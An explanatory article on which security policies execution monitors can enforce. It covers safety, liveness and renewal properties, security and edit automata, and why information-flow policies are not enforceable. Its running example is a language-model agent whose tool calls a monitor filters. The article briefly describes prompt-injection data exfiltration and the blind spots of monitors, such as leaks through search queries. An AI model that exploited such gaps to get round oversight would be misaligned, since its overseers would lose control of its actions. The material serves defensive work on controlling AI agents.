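# Which security policies an execution monitor can enforce, and why information flow is not among them

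## What does an execution monitor see, and what counts as a security policy?

An execution monitor watches the security-relevant actions of a running program one at a time and can intervene before a forbidden one takes effect. Firewalls work this way, and so do the parts of an operating system that check each attempt to open a file. More recently, developers have put such monitors between a language model and the tools it can call, such as an email account or a payment service. In each case, somebody writes rules about what the program may do, and the monitor has to enforce them based on what the program has done so far.

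An execution monitor can enforce some rules but not others, however carefully an engineer builds it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gave the first formal model of monitors that stop a program just before it violates a policy. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) extended the theory to monitors that can do more than stop the program. Both papers rely on a few definitions, and one small example is enough to state them.

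### The target and its monitor

Suppose an agent, a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call, has three tools. `read_private_file` returns the contents of one of the user's files, `search_web` returns text from web pages, and `send_email` sends a message to any address. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains why this combination is dangerous. A language model tends to follow instructions that appear anywhere in its input, so a stranger who plants a sentence on a web page may get the agent to read the user's files and email them out.

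The agent is the *target*, the thing under watch. An *event* is one security-relevant action of the target, here a tool call with its arguments, and a *trace* is the sequence of events in one run. A harmless trace might be:

`search_web("trains to Leeds")`; `read_private_file("diary.txt")`; `send_email("user", "You are free on Friday")`

Traces can be finite or infinite, since an agent that runs as a permanent service has no last event. Let A be the set of all events the target might attempt, A* the set of finite traces over A, and A^∞ the set of all finite and infinite traces over A.

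Whoever sets up the monitor decides what counts as an event. Schneider allows anything from single memory accesses to method calls. For agents, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) records each step as a tool, its arguments and its result, while *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) divides steps more finely, so fetching one web address may produce several events. The choice matters because a rule against sending messages works only if its author has found every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the target. In the example, `search_web` is one of these ways, because the text of a query leaves the machine and could contain a secret. The rules below mention only `send_email`, to keep them short, but a real rule would have to cover searches too.

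The monitor sits between the target and the effects of its events. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor suspends it and computes the state the system would be in if the call ran. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor discards the call and returns an explanation to the agent. Otherwise the tool runs and the monitor keeps the new state. The monitor in Soteria follows a similar process with traces. It adds the proposed call to the list of completed calls and checks the longer list against the rules. The proposed call has arguments but no result yet, because the tool has not run.

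When the monitor decides whether to allow an event, it has only that event and the ones before it. Suppose the agent has just read the diary and asks to search the web. The monitor cannot determine whether an email will follow. It also cannot determine what the agent would have searched for if the diary had been blank, because that would be a different run. And it does not have the program text, from which one might work out everything the target could ever do. Schneider builds these limits into the definition, so it excludes compilers and theorem provers, which analyse program text.

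Soteria contains a mechanism of each kind. Before the agent uses any tool, it writes a plan in a small formal language, and a verifier examines every path through the plan. In one worked example, the plan is to cancel a flight reservation. It looks up the booking, checks how old it is and cancels it, but skips a required check that the passenger has not already flown. The verifier rejects this plan before the agent calls any tools, whereas the monitor can block the cancellation only when the agent attempts it.

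Because the monitor in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* uses no internal state of the agent, the guarantee proved for it holds for any agent, including one that an attacker has taken over. The guarantee instead depends on assumptions about the system around the agent. Every relevant event must reach the monitor, which security engineers call complete mediation. Schneider adds that the target must be unable to tamper with the monitor's memory or rules.

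### Policies and properties

A target can usually produce many different traces, depending on its inputs and, for a language model, on chance. Σ is the set of all these traces. Schneider defines a *security policy* as a predicate P on such sets, and the target satisfies the policy exactly when P(Σ) is true. The definition is deliberately broad so that it covers everything people ordinarily call a security policy. It also can't mention monitors, because then a theorem about which policies monitors can enforce would be circular.

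Most everyday rules need much less than this. To find out whether a target obeys "never send an email after reading a private file", one can go through its traces one by one and look for a read with a send somewhere after it. A policy of this sort is a *property*. Formally, P is a property when there is a predicate P̂ on single traces such that, for every set Σ,

P(Σ) ⇔ for every σ in Σ, P̂(σ).

It follows that if a set of traces satisfies a property, so does every subset of it. A policy that fails this test is not a property. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a policy requiring that the cryptographic keys used across all of a program's executions be uniformly distributed. A set of traces in which every key appears equally often satisfies the policy, but the subset that uses one particular key does not. No individual run is at fault, so a monitor that watches one run cannot detect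 the violation. Noninterference, the policy that secret inputs never influence what an outsider observes, is not a property either.

A property of traces also differs from a test of outcomes. In a task that He et al. report from an airline customer-service benchmark, a user asked to cancel two reservations, and an agent with no monitor cancelled both without checking whether the passenger had flown. The benchmark's evaluator gave full credit because the database ended up as expected, but the trace broke the airline's rule requiring that check before a cancellation.

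### Safety and liveness

Informally, a *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, pinned down what makes the bad thing bad: it occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can make up for it. In the notation of Ligatti and colleagues, P̂ is a safety property when

for every σ in A^∞: if P̂(σ) is false, then σ has a finite prefix σ′ such that P̂(τ) is false for every τ that begins with σ′.

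The policy "never send an email after reading a private file" fits this definition. In any trace that violates it, σ′ is the prefix that ends with the first `send_email` after a private file is read. No later action can undo the violation, because the email has already been sent.

A *liveness property* requires that some good thing eventually happen. Here no finite trace is beyond repair:

for every σ in A*: there is a τ in A^∞ that begins with σ and for which P̂(τ) is true.

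Suppose the user wants every web search to be followed eventually by an email reporting what the agent found. A run that makes two searches and then stops violates this policy, but nobody could have identified a violation before it stopped, because one `send_email` call would still have satisfied the policy. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a payments version, in which a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Soteria tests safety rules before each call, but it tests liveness rules such as these only once the task is complete, when the calls have already run.

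Adding a deadline can turn a requirement that is not a safety property into one that is. If the rule forbids ten events from passing after a search without an email, any violation shows in a finite prefix, so the rule is a safety property. Schneider makes the same observation about access to a shared resource. The requirement that no user waits forever is not a safety property, but it becomes one if the wait is limited to a fixed maximum.

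Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "the agent sends at least one email, and reads no private file before the first". This is not a liveness property, because a trace that consists of a single `read_private_file` violates it however the agent continues. It is not a safety property either, because a trace that consists of a single `search_web` violates it only by containing no email, and the agent can still send one. The rule is the intersection of a safety property (no read before the first email) and a liveness property (an email at some point). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is such an intersection.

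Their proof uses topology, but the construction is short enough to give directly. We identify a property with the set P of traces that satisfy it.

- Let S contain every trace whose finite prefixes can all still grow into some trace in P. S is a safety property, because a trace outside S has a prefix with no continuation in P, and every other trace with that prefix is outside S too.
- Let L contain every trace in P and also every trace outside S. L is a liveness property. Take any finite trace. If some continuation of it lies in P, that continuation is in L. If none does, the trace itself is outside S and so already in L.

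Every trace in P belongs to both S and L, and no other trace does, because the other members of L all lie outside S.

The same paper shows that every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the system has at least two distinct states, so splitting a property into pieces is not informative in itself. The useful piece is S, the tightest safety property that contains P. S captures every requirement of P whose violation shows up in finite time.

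### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues treat a monitor as something that turns the trace σ that the target attempts into the trace τ that takes effect. They require two things of a monitor that enforces a property.

The monitor is *sound* if P̂(τ) is true whatever σ was. The output always obeys the policy.

The monitor is *transparent* if τ is equivalent to σ whenever P̂(σ) is true, so that it preserves the behavior of a target that already obeys the policy. The definition of equivalence can vary by system, as long as the policy never accepts one trace and rejects an equivalent one. The strictest definition, and the easiest to reason about, requires τ and σ to be identical.

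Soundness and transparency are each trivial to achieve alone. A monitor that blocks every tool call is perfectly sound, because it always produces the empty trace, which contains no email after a private read. But it also stops the assistant from doing harmless tasks, such as looking up a train. A monitor that allows every call is perfectly transparent but doesn't prevent any violations.

Sound monitors commonly block harmless runs, and the useless sound monitor is the extreme case. As Schneider points out, a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but it forbids some harmless runs. A ban on all email would guarantee that no email follows a private read, but it would also stop the agent from looking up train times and emailing them to the user. Ray describes the same problem in a statistical setting, where a fallible classifier judges each proposed call and a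 calibration procedure certifies that the classifier will miss no more than a chosen share of violations. A rule that blocks every call can also be certified this way. To tell whether the agent is still useful, we therefore need a figure for wrongly blocked calls as well as the bound on missed violations.

The two accounts of transparency differ over timing, which matters in practice for agents. Ligatti and colleagues compare the whole of σ with the whole of τ, which lets a monitor hold an event back and release it later. Ray requires the two to match at every step, so the monitor can never delay an event in an obedient run. He is concerned with actions that nobody can undo.

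Transparency protects only runs that obey the policy from start to finish. Once the agent attempts a forbidden call, transparency doesn't guarantee that the user's task will get done. He and colleagues measured rule-keeping and task completion separately on the airline benchmark, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model. Over five repetitions, their system, Soteria, broke no rules but completed only 50.8 per cent of the tasks on average. The same model with no guardrail kept all the rules in 65.2 per cent of tasks, and both kept the rules and finished the task in 35.2 per cent. Soteria also gives the agent its verified plan as a guide whenever the monitor blocks a call, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the monitor itself.

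Ligatti and colleagues call a mechanism that is both sound and transparent an *effective enforcer*. Whether a policy has one depends on the policy and on whether the monitor can only halt the target at a forbidden event or can respond in subtler ways. The goal of the theory is to identify which policies have an effective enforcer and what powers that enforcer needs.

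## What can a monitor enforce if its only power is to halt the target?

The simplest monitor either lets an event pass or halts the target before the event takes effect. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. He derived three conditions from what the monitor can observe and do, and together they amount to the definition of safety. Some safety properties can't be enforced this way, and Ligatti and colleagues later worked out exactly which ones can.

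### Why the policy must be a safety property

A halting monitor needs a test for when to stop a run, and it can apply that test only to the current run. The test is therefore a predicate P̂ on single traces, so any policy the monitor can enforce must be a property.

Another condition follows from the fact that a run may end at any moment. Take again the rule that an email must follow every web search, which a search alone breaks and a later email repairs. When the agent attempts the search, the monitor has to choose. If it lets the search pass, the agent may crash before it writes the email, and an invalid trace has taken effect. If it halts the agent, it may have cut off a run that was about to obey the rule. Neither choice enforces the policy. A halting monitor can therefore cope only with policies under which an invalid finite trace has no valid continuation:

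for every finite trace τ: if P̂(τ) is false, then P̂(τ;σ) is false for every σ,

where τ;σ is τ followed by σ. Schneider calls a policy of this kind prefix closed.

The remaining condition is that every violation must show after finitely many events, because a monitor that halts a run has to do so at some point in it. Take the rule that the agent must eventually stop. Every finite trace obeys this rule and every infinite trace breaks it. The rule is prefix closed, since it has no invalid finite traces at all. Yet a monitor that watches an agent run on and on never reaches an event at which the rule has been broken. It could halt every agent after a thousand events, but then it would also cut off an agent that was going to stop by itself after a thousand and one. So the policy must satisfy:

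for every trace σ: if P̂(σ) is false, then P̂(σ′) is false for some finite prefix σ′ of σ.

To show safety, let σ be any invalid trace. By the condition on finite violations, some finite prefix σ′ of σ is also invalid. By prefix closure, every trace that begins with σ′ is invalid. So every invalid trace has a finite prefix that no later events can make valid, which is the definition of a safety property.

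The converse also holds. If P̂ is a safety property, every invalid trace σ has an irreparable prefix σ′. Since σ′ is a continuation of itself, it is invalid, which gives the condition on finite violations. If σ is finite, every continuation of σ also begins with σ′ and is therefore invalid, which gives prefix closure. The three conditions therefore describe exactly the safety properties.

Researchers who verify hardware and software designs call σ′ a bad prefix. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) illustrates the idea with a language of two infinite words, 000… and 111…. Every other infinite word of zeros and ones has a finite prefix containing both digits, and no word in the language starts with such a prefix. The equivalent rule for an agent would be that it may use only the tool it picks first, so its first change of tool would complete a bad prefix.

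Before Schneider, John Rushby concluded in 1989 that security kernels, the small trusted cores of some operating systems, can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties. According to Schneider, Rushby's argument was informal and depended on the particular operations a kernel supports. Schneider's conditions refer only to traces, so they apply equally to a kernel, a firewall or a filter on tool calls.

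### The security automaton

To write down policies of this kind, Schneider used a state machine from his earlier work with Bowen Alpern. A Büchi automaton is a state machine that reads infinite sequences, and Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, characterised safety and liveness by the structure of the automaton that specifies a property. Schneider gave the name *security automata* to a class of these machines that accept safety properties. A security automaton consists of

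- a countable set Q of states,
- a set Q₀ ⊆ Q of initial states,
- a countable set I of input symbols, which here are the events of the target,
- a transition function δ, which gives for each state q and symbol s the set δ(q, s) of states the machine may move to.

The security automaton keeps a set Q′ of the states it could currently be in, beginning with Q′ = Q₀. When it reads a symbol s, it replaces Q′ with the union of the sets δ(q, s) for all q in Q′. If Q′ becomes empty, no transition exists and the automaton rejects the input. It accepts every sequence, finite or infinite, on which this never happens. Because it doesn't also have to visit designated states infinitely often to accept an infinite input, as an ordinary Büchi automaton does, it cannot require that anything good happen.

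Schneider's first example is a policy he labels "No Send after FileRead". Its automaton has two states. It starts in the state "no file read", where any event other than a file read leaves it. A file read moves it to the state "file read", where any event other than a send leaves it. There is no transition for a send from "file read". For the three-tool agent, the transitions are these:

| Current state | `search_web` | `read_private_file` | `send_email` |
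|---|---|---|---|
| no file read | no file read | file read | no file read |
| file read | file read | file read | no transition: halt |

Consider first a run in which the agent looks up a train, tells the user about it and then opens the diary:

`search_web("trains to Leeds")`; `send_email("user", "The 9.15 is direct")`; `read_private_file("diary.txt")`

The automaton stays in "no file read" for the search and the email, and moves to "file read" when the agent opens the diary. Each event has a transition, so the automaton accepts the trace. The agent may continue searching and reading indefinitely.

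Now change the order, so that the agent checks the diary before it writes:

`search_web("trains to Leeds")`; `read_private_file("diary.txt")`; `send_email("user", "You are free on Friday")`

The search leaves the automaton in "no file read", and the read moves it to "file read". When the agent tries to send the email, the automaton has no transition for that action, so the monitor halts the agent. Only the search and the read take effect.

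This run was harmless because the message went to the user, but the monitor would also have halted an agent that was about to mail the diary to a stranger. Halting both is consistent with transparency, since the policy as written forbids both emails. To allow only the harmless one, the policy has to change. Schneider labels each transition with a predicate, a computable yes-or-no test that can examine the event's arguments. If the loop at "file read" admits every event except an email to someone other than the user, the monitor allows the message about Friday and still stops the one to the stranger.

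Drawings become unreadable when a policy needs many states, so Schneider also writes automata as short programs. Variables hold the current state, and each rule has a condition on the event and the variables, followed by an update to the variables. "No Send after FileRead" needs one variable, which starts at 0, and three rules:

- if the variable is 0 and the event is not a file read, change nothing;
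- if the variable is 0 and the event is a file read, set the variable to 1;
- if the variable is 1 and the event is not a send, change nothing.

An event that fits none of the rules halts the target.

To enforce the policy, the monitor simulates the automaton alongside the target. Each step the target is about to take produces a symbol, and the step goes ahead only if the automaton has a transition for that symbol. This need not be slow because, as Schneider points out, the monitor can ignore any symbol that would leave the automaton's state unchanged. In the example, the monitor only has to check for file reads until the first one occurs, and then only for emails. Memory protection can work the same way, with the hardware set to interrupt the program only at the memory references the automaton needs to check.

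Schneider and Úlfar Erlingsson also built prototypes, called SASI, that merge the automaton into the target's machine code. The prototypes add variables to store the automaton's state, and instructions to halt the target when the automaton has no transition for the next step. Schneider's definition of an execution monitor excludes such tools because they modify the target before it runs, but the inserted code does the same checking as a monitor.

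Monitors for language-model agents usually refuse a forbidden call and let the agent try something else. Schneider also considered monitors that notify the target of a refusal. A monitor that can either halt or notify the target can enforce the same policies as one that can only halt. A monitor that can only notify can enforce fewer, because some safety properties can leave the target with no permitted step it can take instead. Schneider's example is a rule that a user must get access to a resource within a fixed number of steps. At the limit, the only permitted step is to grant access, and the target may be unable to do so. Refusing individual calls therefore does not let an agent's monitor enforce anything beyond safety properties.

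### Access control, availability and information flow

Schneider applied the result to three general kinds of security policy. Access control restricts which operations a principal (a user, or a program acting for one) may perform on which objects. This is a safety property because every violation has a bad prefix that ends where the principal attempts a forbidden operation.

The list of permitted operations can change during the run. In an automaton that Schneider bases on a 1974 model by Butler Lampson, the state consists of a set of principals, a set of objects and a set A of triples (p, o, r), each meaning that principal p has right r to object o. The monitor allows an operation only if A contains the triple it needs. The monitor also checks each attempt to grant or remove a right, allows it only if the principal has a special control right over the object, and then updates A. If a user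 withdraws an agent's right to read the diary during a run, the monitor will halt the agent the next time it tries to read the diary.

Many other practical policies are in the same class. Ligatti and colleagues list several that researchers have enforced by halting alone. One is the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's. Another is stack inspection in Java, which grants or denies access based on the history of function calls and returns.

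Availability, the requirement that no user waits forever for a resource, is not a safety property, so no halting monitor can enforce it. Limiting the wait can make it enforceable, depending on how the rule is worded. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) discusses a rule that a program must release any resource it acquires, and must do so within ten steps. The paper classifies this rule as a mixture of safety and liveness. A program that has held the resource for eight steps violates the rule if it stops there, but can still satisfy it by releasing the resource at the ninth step. Schneider's version forbids only waits that exceed the limit, so a program that stops after eight steps satisfies a rule of that form even if it still holds the resource. A halting monitor can therefore enforce "no program holds a resource for more than ten steps" but not "every program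 releases its resources within ten steps", although an administrator might write either with the same aim.

Schneider's example from electronic commerce has the same gap. A customer pays for a service, and the policy is that the seller may then do nothing except provide it. A security automaton can easily express this policy by allowing only the transition for serving that customer after a payment. The monitor prevents the seller from turning to other business, but the seller can keep the money and stop. A guarantee that payment leads to service is not a safety property, so the automaton cannot express it.

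Information-flow policies, such as noninterference, are not properties, because whether a secret influences an output in one run depends on what the output would have been in other runs. No execution monitor can therefore enforce them exactly. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy that rules it out. He mentions that a system that runs downloaded code might prevent leaks by forbidding the code to send messages after reading files.

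### Running several monitors together

Suppose that, besides "No Send after FileRead", the user wants the agent to send at most two emails per run. A second automaton can enforce this with states for zero, one and two emails sent, and no transition for a third email. If every event goes through both monitors before reaching the agent's tools, it takes effect only when both allow it. Schneider shows that, in general, monitors combined this way enforce the conjunction of their policies, so a trace must satisfy all of them.

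This is because halting can never break a safety property. When one monitor halts the agent, it leaves a prefix of the trace the agent attempted, and every prefix of a valid trace is valid. The email counter can therefore stop a run at any point without violating the rule about files. Halting can, however, break policies outside the safety class. If another rule required an email after every search, the counter could break it by halting the agent between a search and its email.

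The conjunction is also a safety property. Any trace that violates it violates at least one of the separate policies, and a bad prefix for that policy is a bad prefix for the conjunction. One can therefore build a single automaton that rejects whenever either machine would. Each of its states is a pair, with one state from each machine. In the example it has six states.

Schneider nevertheless recommends keeping the automata separate, because people find one large policy hard to understand. Separate automata can also run in different places. If all the events a rule mentions occur in one component, such as a computer in a network, that component can enforce the rule alone. The administrator then has to trust only that component to enforce it, and the computers exchange fewer messages.

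### Which safety properties have a halting monitor?

Schneider's theorem shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, and he notes that some safety properties cannot be enforced by any monitor. Finding the exact class of enforceable policies requires describing what a monitor does to a trace as well as which traces it rejects. Bauer and colleagues did this for finite traces by treating the security automaton as a machine that transforms one sequence of events into another. If the automaton has a transition for the next event, it outputs the event and changes state. Otherwise the output ends there.

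Ligatti and colleagues extended the account to infinite traces. Their *truncation automaton* is a security automaton with one initial state q₀ and a transition function

δ : Q × A → Q ∪ {halt},

where A is the set of events. The function must be computable and must give exactly one answer for each state and event. Their first theorem states that some truncation automaton enforces a property P̂ if and only if

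1. P̂ is a safety property,
2. P̂ is true of the empty trace, and
3. an algorithm can decide, for every finite trace σ, whether P̂(σ) is true.

Here, "enforces" means that the automaton is sound and transparent in the strictest sense, so it outputs every valid trace unchanged.

To see that these requirements are enough, let the automaton's state be the whole trace so far, starting from the empty trace. When the target attempts an event a after the trace σ, the automaton computes P̂(σ;a). If the result is true, it lets the event pass and moves to the state σ;a. Otherwise, it halts. Its output is always a valid trace, because the empty trace is valid and each event passes only if the extended trace is valid. An invalid input has an invalid finite prefix, and the automaton halts before completing it. A valid input passes in full because all its prefixes are valid.

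To see that safety is also necessary, suppose that some automaton enforces a property that is not a safety property. Then there is an invalid trace σ whose every finite prefix has some valid continuation. The automaton must let each of these prefixes pass, because the target might go on to produce the valid continuation, which the automaton must output unchanged. But if every finite prefix of σ passes, so does all of σ, and the output is invalid. The search without an email is an example where σ is finite, and the agent that never stops is one where σ is infinite.

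The empty trace must satisfy the policy because a monitor that can only halt the target cannot add events. The output is the empty trace if the target does nothing or if its first event is forbidden. This requirement excludes only one safety property, the one that no trace satisfies. If the empty trace violates a safety property, it is a bad prefix, and since every trace begins with it, every trace is invalid. Bauer and colleagues had assumed that not running a program is always acceptable.

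A related problem arises if stopping is itself an event. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider mark the end of a run with a special event that the policy can inspect. The rule "never stop" then becomes a safety property, because the stop event completes a bad prefix. But a monitor that halts the target to enforce this rule produces the stop event and so breaks the rule. The same problem arises if a program must perform some action before it stops, such as logging out of an account, because a monitor that halts the program while it is still logged in breaks the rule. Hamlen and colleagues conclude that Schneider's conditions give only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce, since the policy must also permit whatever the monitor does when it intervenes.

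Requiring an algorithm is more restrictive. Suppose the agent gains a tool `run_code`, and the user forbids the agent to start any program that would run forever. This policy is a safety property, since a bad prefix ends with the call that starts such a program, and the empty trace obeys the policy. But to judge a call, the monitor would have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

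A halting monitor can enforce P̂ only if some algorithm decides P̂ on finite traces. If a truncation automaton enforces P̂, then anyone can decide P̂(σ) for a finite trace σ by feeding σ to the automaton and checking whether all of it comes out. No such algorithm is needed for infinite traces, because the monitor only ever checks the events so far and the one that the target is attempting.

Schneider had left this requirement implicit, and Hamlen and colleagues credit Mahesh Viswanathan with stating it in 2000. They show why it is needed with a model in which the first event of every trace contains the program's text. Without the requirement, an imaginary monitor with unlimited computing power could enforce "this program must eventually halt" by determining at the first event whether the program halts, even though the rule is a liveness property. A real monitor can only enforce a stricter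 rule that it can check. For `run_code`, it might simulate each program for a hundred steps and allow only those that stop by then, but this would refuse many harmless programs that take longer.

The class grows slightly if transparency lets a monitor replace a valid trace with an equivalent one. For example, in a system where locking a file and then unlocking it has the same effect as doing nothing, a policy might permit only the empty trace and a lock followed by an unlock. This policy is not a safety property, because the lock alone is invalid but adding the unlock makes it valid. A monitor can still enforce it by halting every target at its first event, because the resulting empty trace is equivalent to the other valid trace. Ligatti and colleagues prove a second theorem that covers such cases. They expect these cases to be uncommon in practice, and regard the class of decidable safety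 properties that the empty trace satisfies as the better measure of what halting can achieve.

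## What does a monitor gain if it can withhold and insert actions?

A monitor that can only halt the target must allow each event or halt the target as soon as it attempts the event, so it cannot enforce the rule that an email must follow every web search. A monitor that can withhold events could enforce this rule by holding each search back until the target attempts the email. Ligatti and colleagues model such a monitor as an *edit automaton*, which can withhold the target's events and insert events of its own. They prove that edit automata can enforce every policy that a halting monitor can, and many others that are not safety properties.

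### Insertion and suppression

An edit automaton has a set of states Q, which may be infinite, an initial state q₀ and a transition function

δ : Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·}),

where · is the empty sequence. As in a truncation automaton, the function must be computable and give exactly one answer each time. Given the current state q and the event a that the target is attempting, it returns a new state together with either an event or ·. Each kind of answer has its own rule:

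- *Insertion.* If δ(q, a) = (q′, a′), the automaton outputs a′ and moves to q′. The target's event a is still pending, so the automaton examines it again from q′.
- *Suppression.* If δ(q, a) = (q′, ·), the automaton outputs nothing, removes a from the input and moves to q′.

Only the automaton's output takes effect. Neither the insertion rule nor the suppression rule lets an event through, but the automaton can accept an event a by inserting a copy of it and then suppressing the original. It needs an extra state between these steps to record that it has already inserted the copy. To replace an event, it inserts a different one before suppressing the original, and to add several events, it applies the insertion rule repeatedly. To halt the target, it moves to a state in which it suppresses all further events.

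A real monitor would do each of these in one step, and an earlier version of the model had separate rules for them. Ligatti and colleagues found the two-rule version easier to reason about, and adding the other rules back would not invalidate their results.

Both rules require a pending event, so the automaton cannot act after the target's last event. Since any event may be the last, the automaton's output must be valid each time it finishes handling one.

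### The ledger example

Suppose a bookkeeping program has a `write` event, which changes a ledger, and a `log` event, which adds an entry to a log. The policy is that every batch of ledger writes ends with a log entry. A finite trace obeys the policy if it is empty or ends with `log`. An infinite trace obeys it if every `write` has a later `log`.

The program attempts `write`, `write`, `log`, `write`. An edit automaton can enforce the policy by holding back the writes until the log entry arrives:

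| Event attempted | Is the attempted trace valid? | Events withheld afterwards | Total output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `write` | no | `write` | nothing |
| `write` | no | `write`, `write` | nothing |
| `log` | yes | none | `write`, `write`, `log` |
| `write` | no | `write` | `write`, `write`, `log` |

If the program stops here, the withheld write never takes effect, and the ledger contains only the completed batch. If the program attempts another `log`, the automaton releases the withheld write and the new log entry together.

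A halting monitor fails at the first `write` for the same reason as with the search and the email. Letting the write pass is unsafe, and halting would stop a run that may go on to produce the valid trace `write`, `write`, `log`.

Inserting events does not help much by itself here. A monitor could add its own log entry after every write, and its output would always obey the policy. But it would turn the valid trace `write`, `write`, `log` into `write`, `log`, `write`, `log`, `log`, so it would not be transparent in the strict sense. The monitor has to withhold the writes and then insert exactly the events it withheld.

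Ligatti and colleagues call this technique feigning acceptance, because the target carries on as if its events had taken effect. Databases do something similar when they record a transaction's changes in an intentions file and apply them only once the transaction is complete. A virtual machine can also run a program's actions but hide them until they turn out to be valid.

### How the automaton releases withheld events

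The same technique works for many policies. In their proof, Ligatti and colleagues give one transition function for all of them, which needs only a test for whether a finite trace is valid. Each state has three parts: the output so far, τ; the events currently withheld, σ; and a flag, which is 1 while the automaton is releasing events and 0 otherwise. At the start, τ and σ are empty and the flag is 0. When the target attempts an event a, the automaton does the following:

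- If the flag is 0 and P̂(τ;σ;a) is false, it suppresses a and adds it to the end of σ.
- If the flag is 0 and P̂(τ;σ;a) is true, it inserts the first event of σ;a, keeps the rest as the new σ and sets the flag to 1.
- If the flag is 1 and σ is not empty, it removes the first event from σ and inserts it.
- If the flag is 1 and σ is empty, it suppresses a and sets the flag back to 0.

In the ledger example, the automaton suppresses each `write` in a single step. The `log` takes four steps. When it arrives, σ holds two writes, and `write`, `write`, `log` passes the validity test. The automaton inserts the first write, then the second, then a copy of the log entry, while the program's own `log` is still pending. It then suppresses the original `log`.

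After the automaton processes each event, its output is the longest valid prefix of the trace the target has attempted so far. This is enough to enforce the policy on finite traces, because the output is valid and the automaton outputs a valid trace in full, since such a trace is its own longest valid prefix.

### Renewal properties

A ledger program that writes, logs and then writes forever produces an invalid infinite trace. The automaton correctly outputs the first write and the log entry, then withholds everything else. (The store of withheld events grows without limit, but an edit automaton may have infinitely many states.) A program that forever alternates writes and log entries produces a valid trace, and the automaton eventually releases every event in it because the trace has infinitely many valid prefixes. The invalid trace has only two, the empty trace and `write`, `log`.

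A *renewal property* is a property for which this count always gives the right answer:

for every infinite trace σ: P̂(σ) is true if and only if P̂(σ′) is true for infinitely many finite prefixes σ′ of σ.

Equivalently, an infinite trace is valid exactly when every finite prefix of it can be extended to a longer, valid prefix of the same trace. The definition doesn't restrict finite traces, so a trace may switch between valid and invalid any number of times as it grows.

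Ligatti and colleagues call a property *reasonable* if the empty trace satisfies it and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite trace does. They prove (Theorem 3) that each reasonable renewal property has an edit automaton that enforces it, in the strict sense that the automaton outputs each valid trace unchanged. The ledger policy is a reasonable renewal property.

To prove the theorem for infinite traces, suppose first that the target's trace is invalid. It then has only finitely many valid prefixes, and the automaton outputs the longest of them and nothing more, which is a finite valid trace. If the target's trace is valid, it has infinitely many valid prefixes, so the automaton eventually releases every event.

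An edit automaton can also enforce a policy that is not a renewal property in one exceptional case, which the theorem does not rule out. Suppose a service must either never start, or start and then send only heartbeat signals forever. The valid traces are the empty trace and the infinite trace of `start` followed by endless `heartbeat`s. The infinite trace's only valid finite prefix is the empty trace, so the policy is not a renewal property. But once the service attempts `start`, only one valid continuation exists, and the automaton can compute it. It can output `start` and then insert heartbeats forever without checking the service again. From then on, its output is invalid at every finite stage, but this is harmless because the automaton is certain to continue.

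Theorem 4 adds this case and gives the exact limit. Some edit automaton enforces P̂ if and only if P̂ is reasonable and, for every infinite trace σ, P̂(σ) is true exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

1. every finite prefix of σ extends to a valid finite prefix of σ, or
2. σ is valid and has a finite prefix after which σ is the only valid continuation, and an algorithm can compute the existence and the events of σ from that prefix.

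Ligatti and colleagues believe the exception adds little to what edit automata can do. When it applies, the monitor takes over the rest of the run, so there is little reason to have a target program.

### Which policies are renewal properties?

Every safety property is a renewal property. If an infinite trace obeys a safety property, so do all of its infinitely many prefixes. If it violates the property, some prefix does too, as does every longer prefix, so only finitely many are valid. For a safety property, the general construction behaves like a halting monitor. Under "No Send after FileRead", it releases each event at once until the agent attempts a forbidden email. It then suppresses that email and everything after it, because no continuation is valid.

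Many liveness properties are renewal properties too. Ligatti and colleagues discuss an "eventually audits" policy, under which a program that does anything at all must at some point perform an audit. This is a liveness property, because adding an audit makes any finite trace valid. It is also a renewal property, because every prefix that includes the audit is valid, and if the audit never happens, only the empty prefix is valid. A monitor enforces the policy by withholding the program's actions until the audit and letting everything pass afterwards.

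Other renewal properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, one policy lets a user obtain credentials any number of times before logging in and repeat this process indefinitely, but forbids logging in as root, the account with full control of the system. A run that has obtained credentials but not yet logged in is invalid but can still become valid, so the policy isn't a safety property. A run that has logged in as root can never become valid, so it isn't a liveness property either. More generally, any policy that requires a run to consist of complete valid transactions is a renewal property, because an infinite run of this kind is valid at the end of each transaction.

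Some useful policies remain out of reach. One is the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. Write oᵢ for opening resource i and cᵢ for closing it, and consider the infinite trace

o₁; o₂; c₁; o₃; c₂; o₄; c₃; …

The program closes each resource shortly after opening the next one, so the trace as a whole is valid. But after every event at least one resource is still open, so the only valid prefix is the empty one. An edit automaton would have to output the whole trace if the program kept going, but it could never safely release any of it, because the program might stop with a resource open. The exception in Theorem 4 doesn't help, because the program always has many valid ways to continue.

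The same problem arises with just two resources if the program always opens one before closing the other. It does not arise with a single resource, because the program must close the resource before opening it again, and each opening and its closing form a transaction.

Termination is unenforceable for the opposite reason. If the policy requires the program to stop eventually, every finite trace is valid, so the automaton has to release each event at once in case it is the last. When a program never stops, the automaton therefore outputs the entire invalid trace.

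The examples fall into these classes:

| Policy | Safety | Liveness | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email after a file read | yes | no | yes |
| Every batch of writes ends with a log entry | no | yes | yes |
| A program that does anything eventually audits | no | yes | yes |
| Obtain credentials and log in, never as root | no | no | yes |
| Close every opened resource | no | yes | no |
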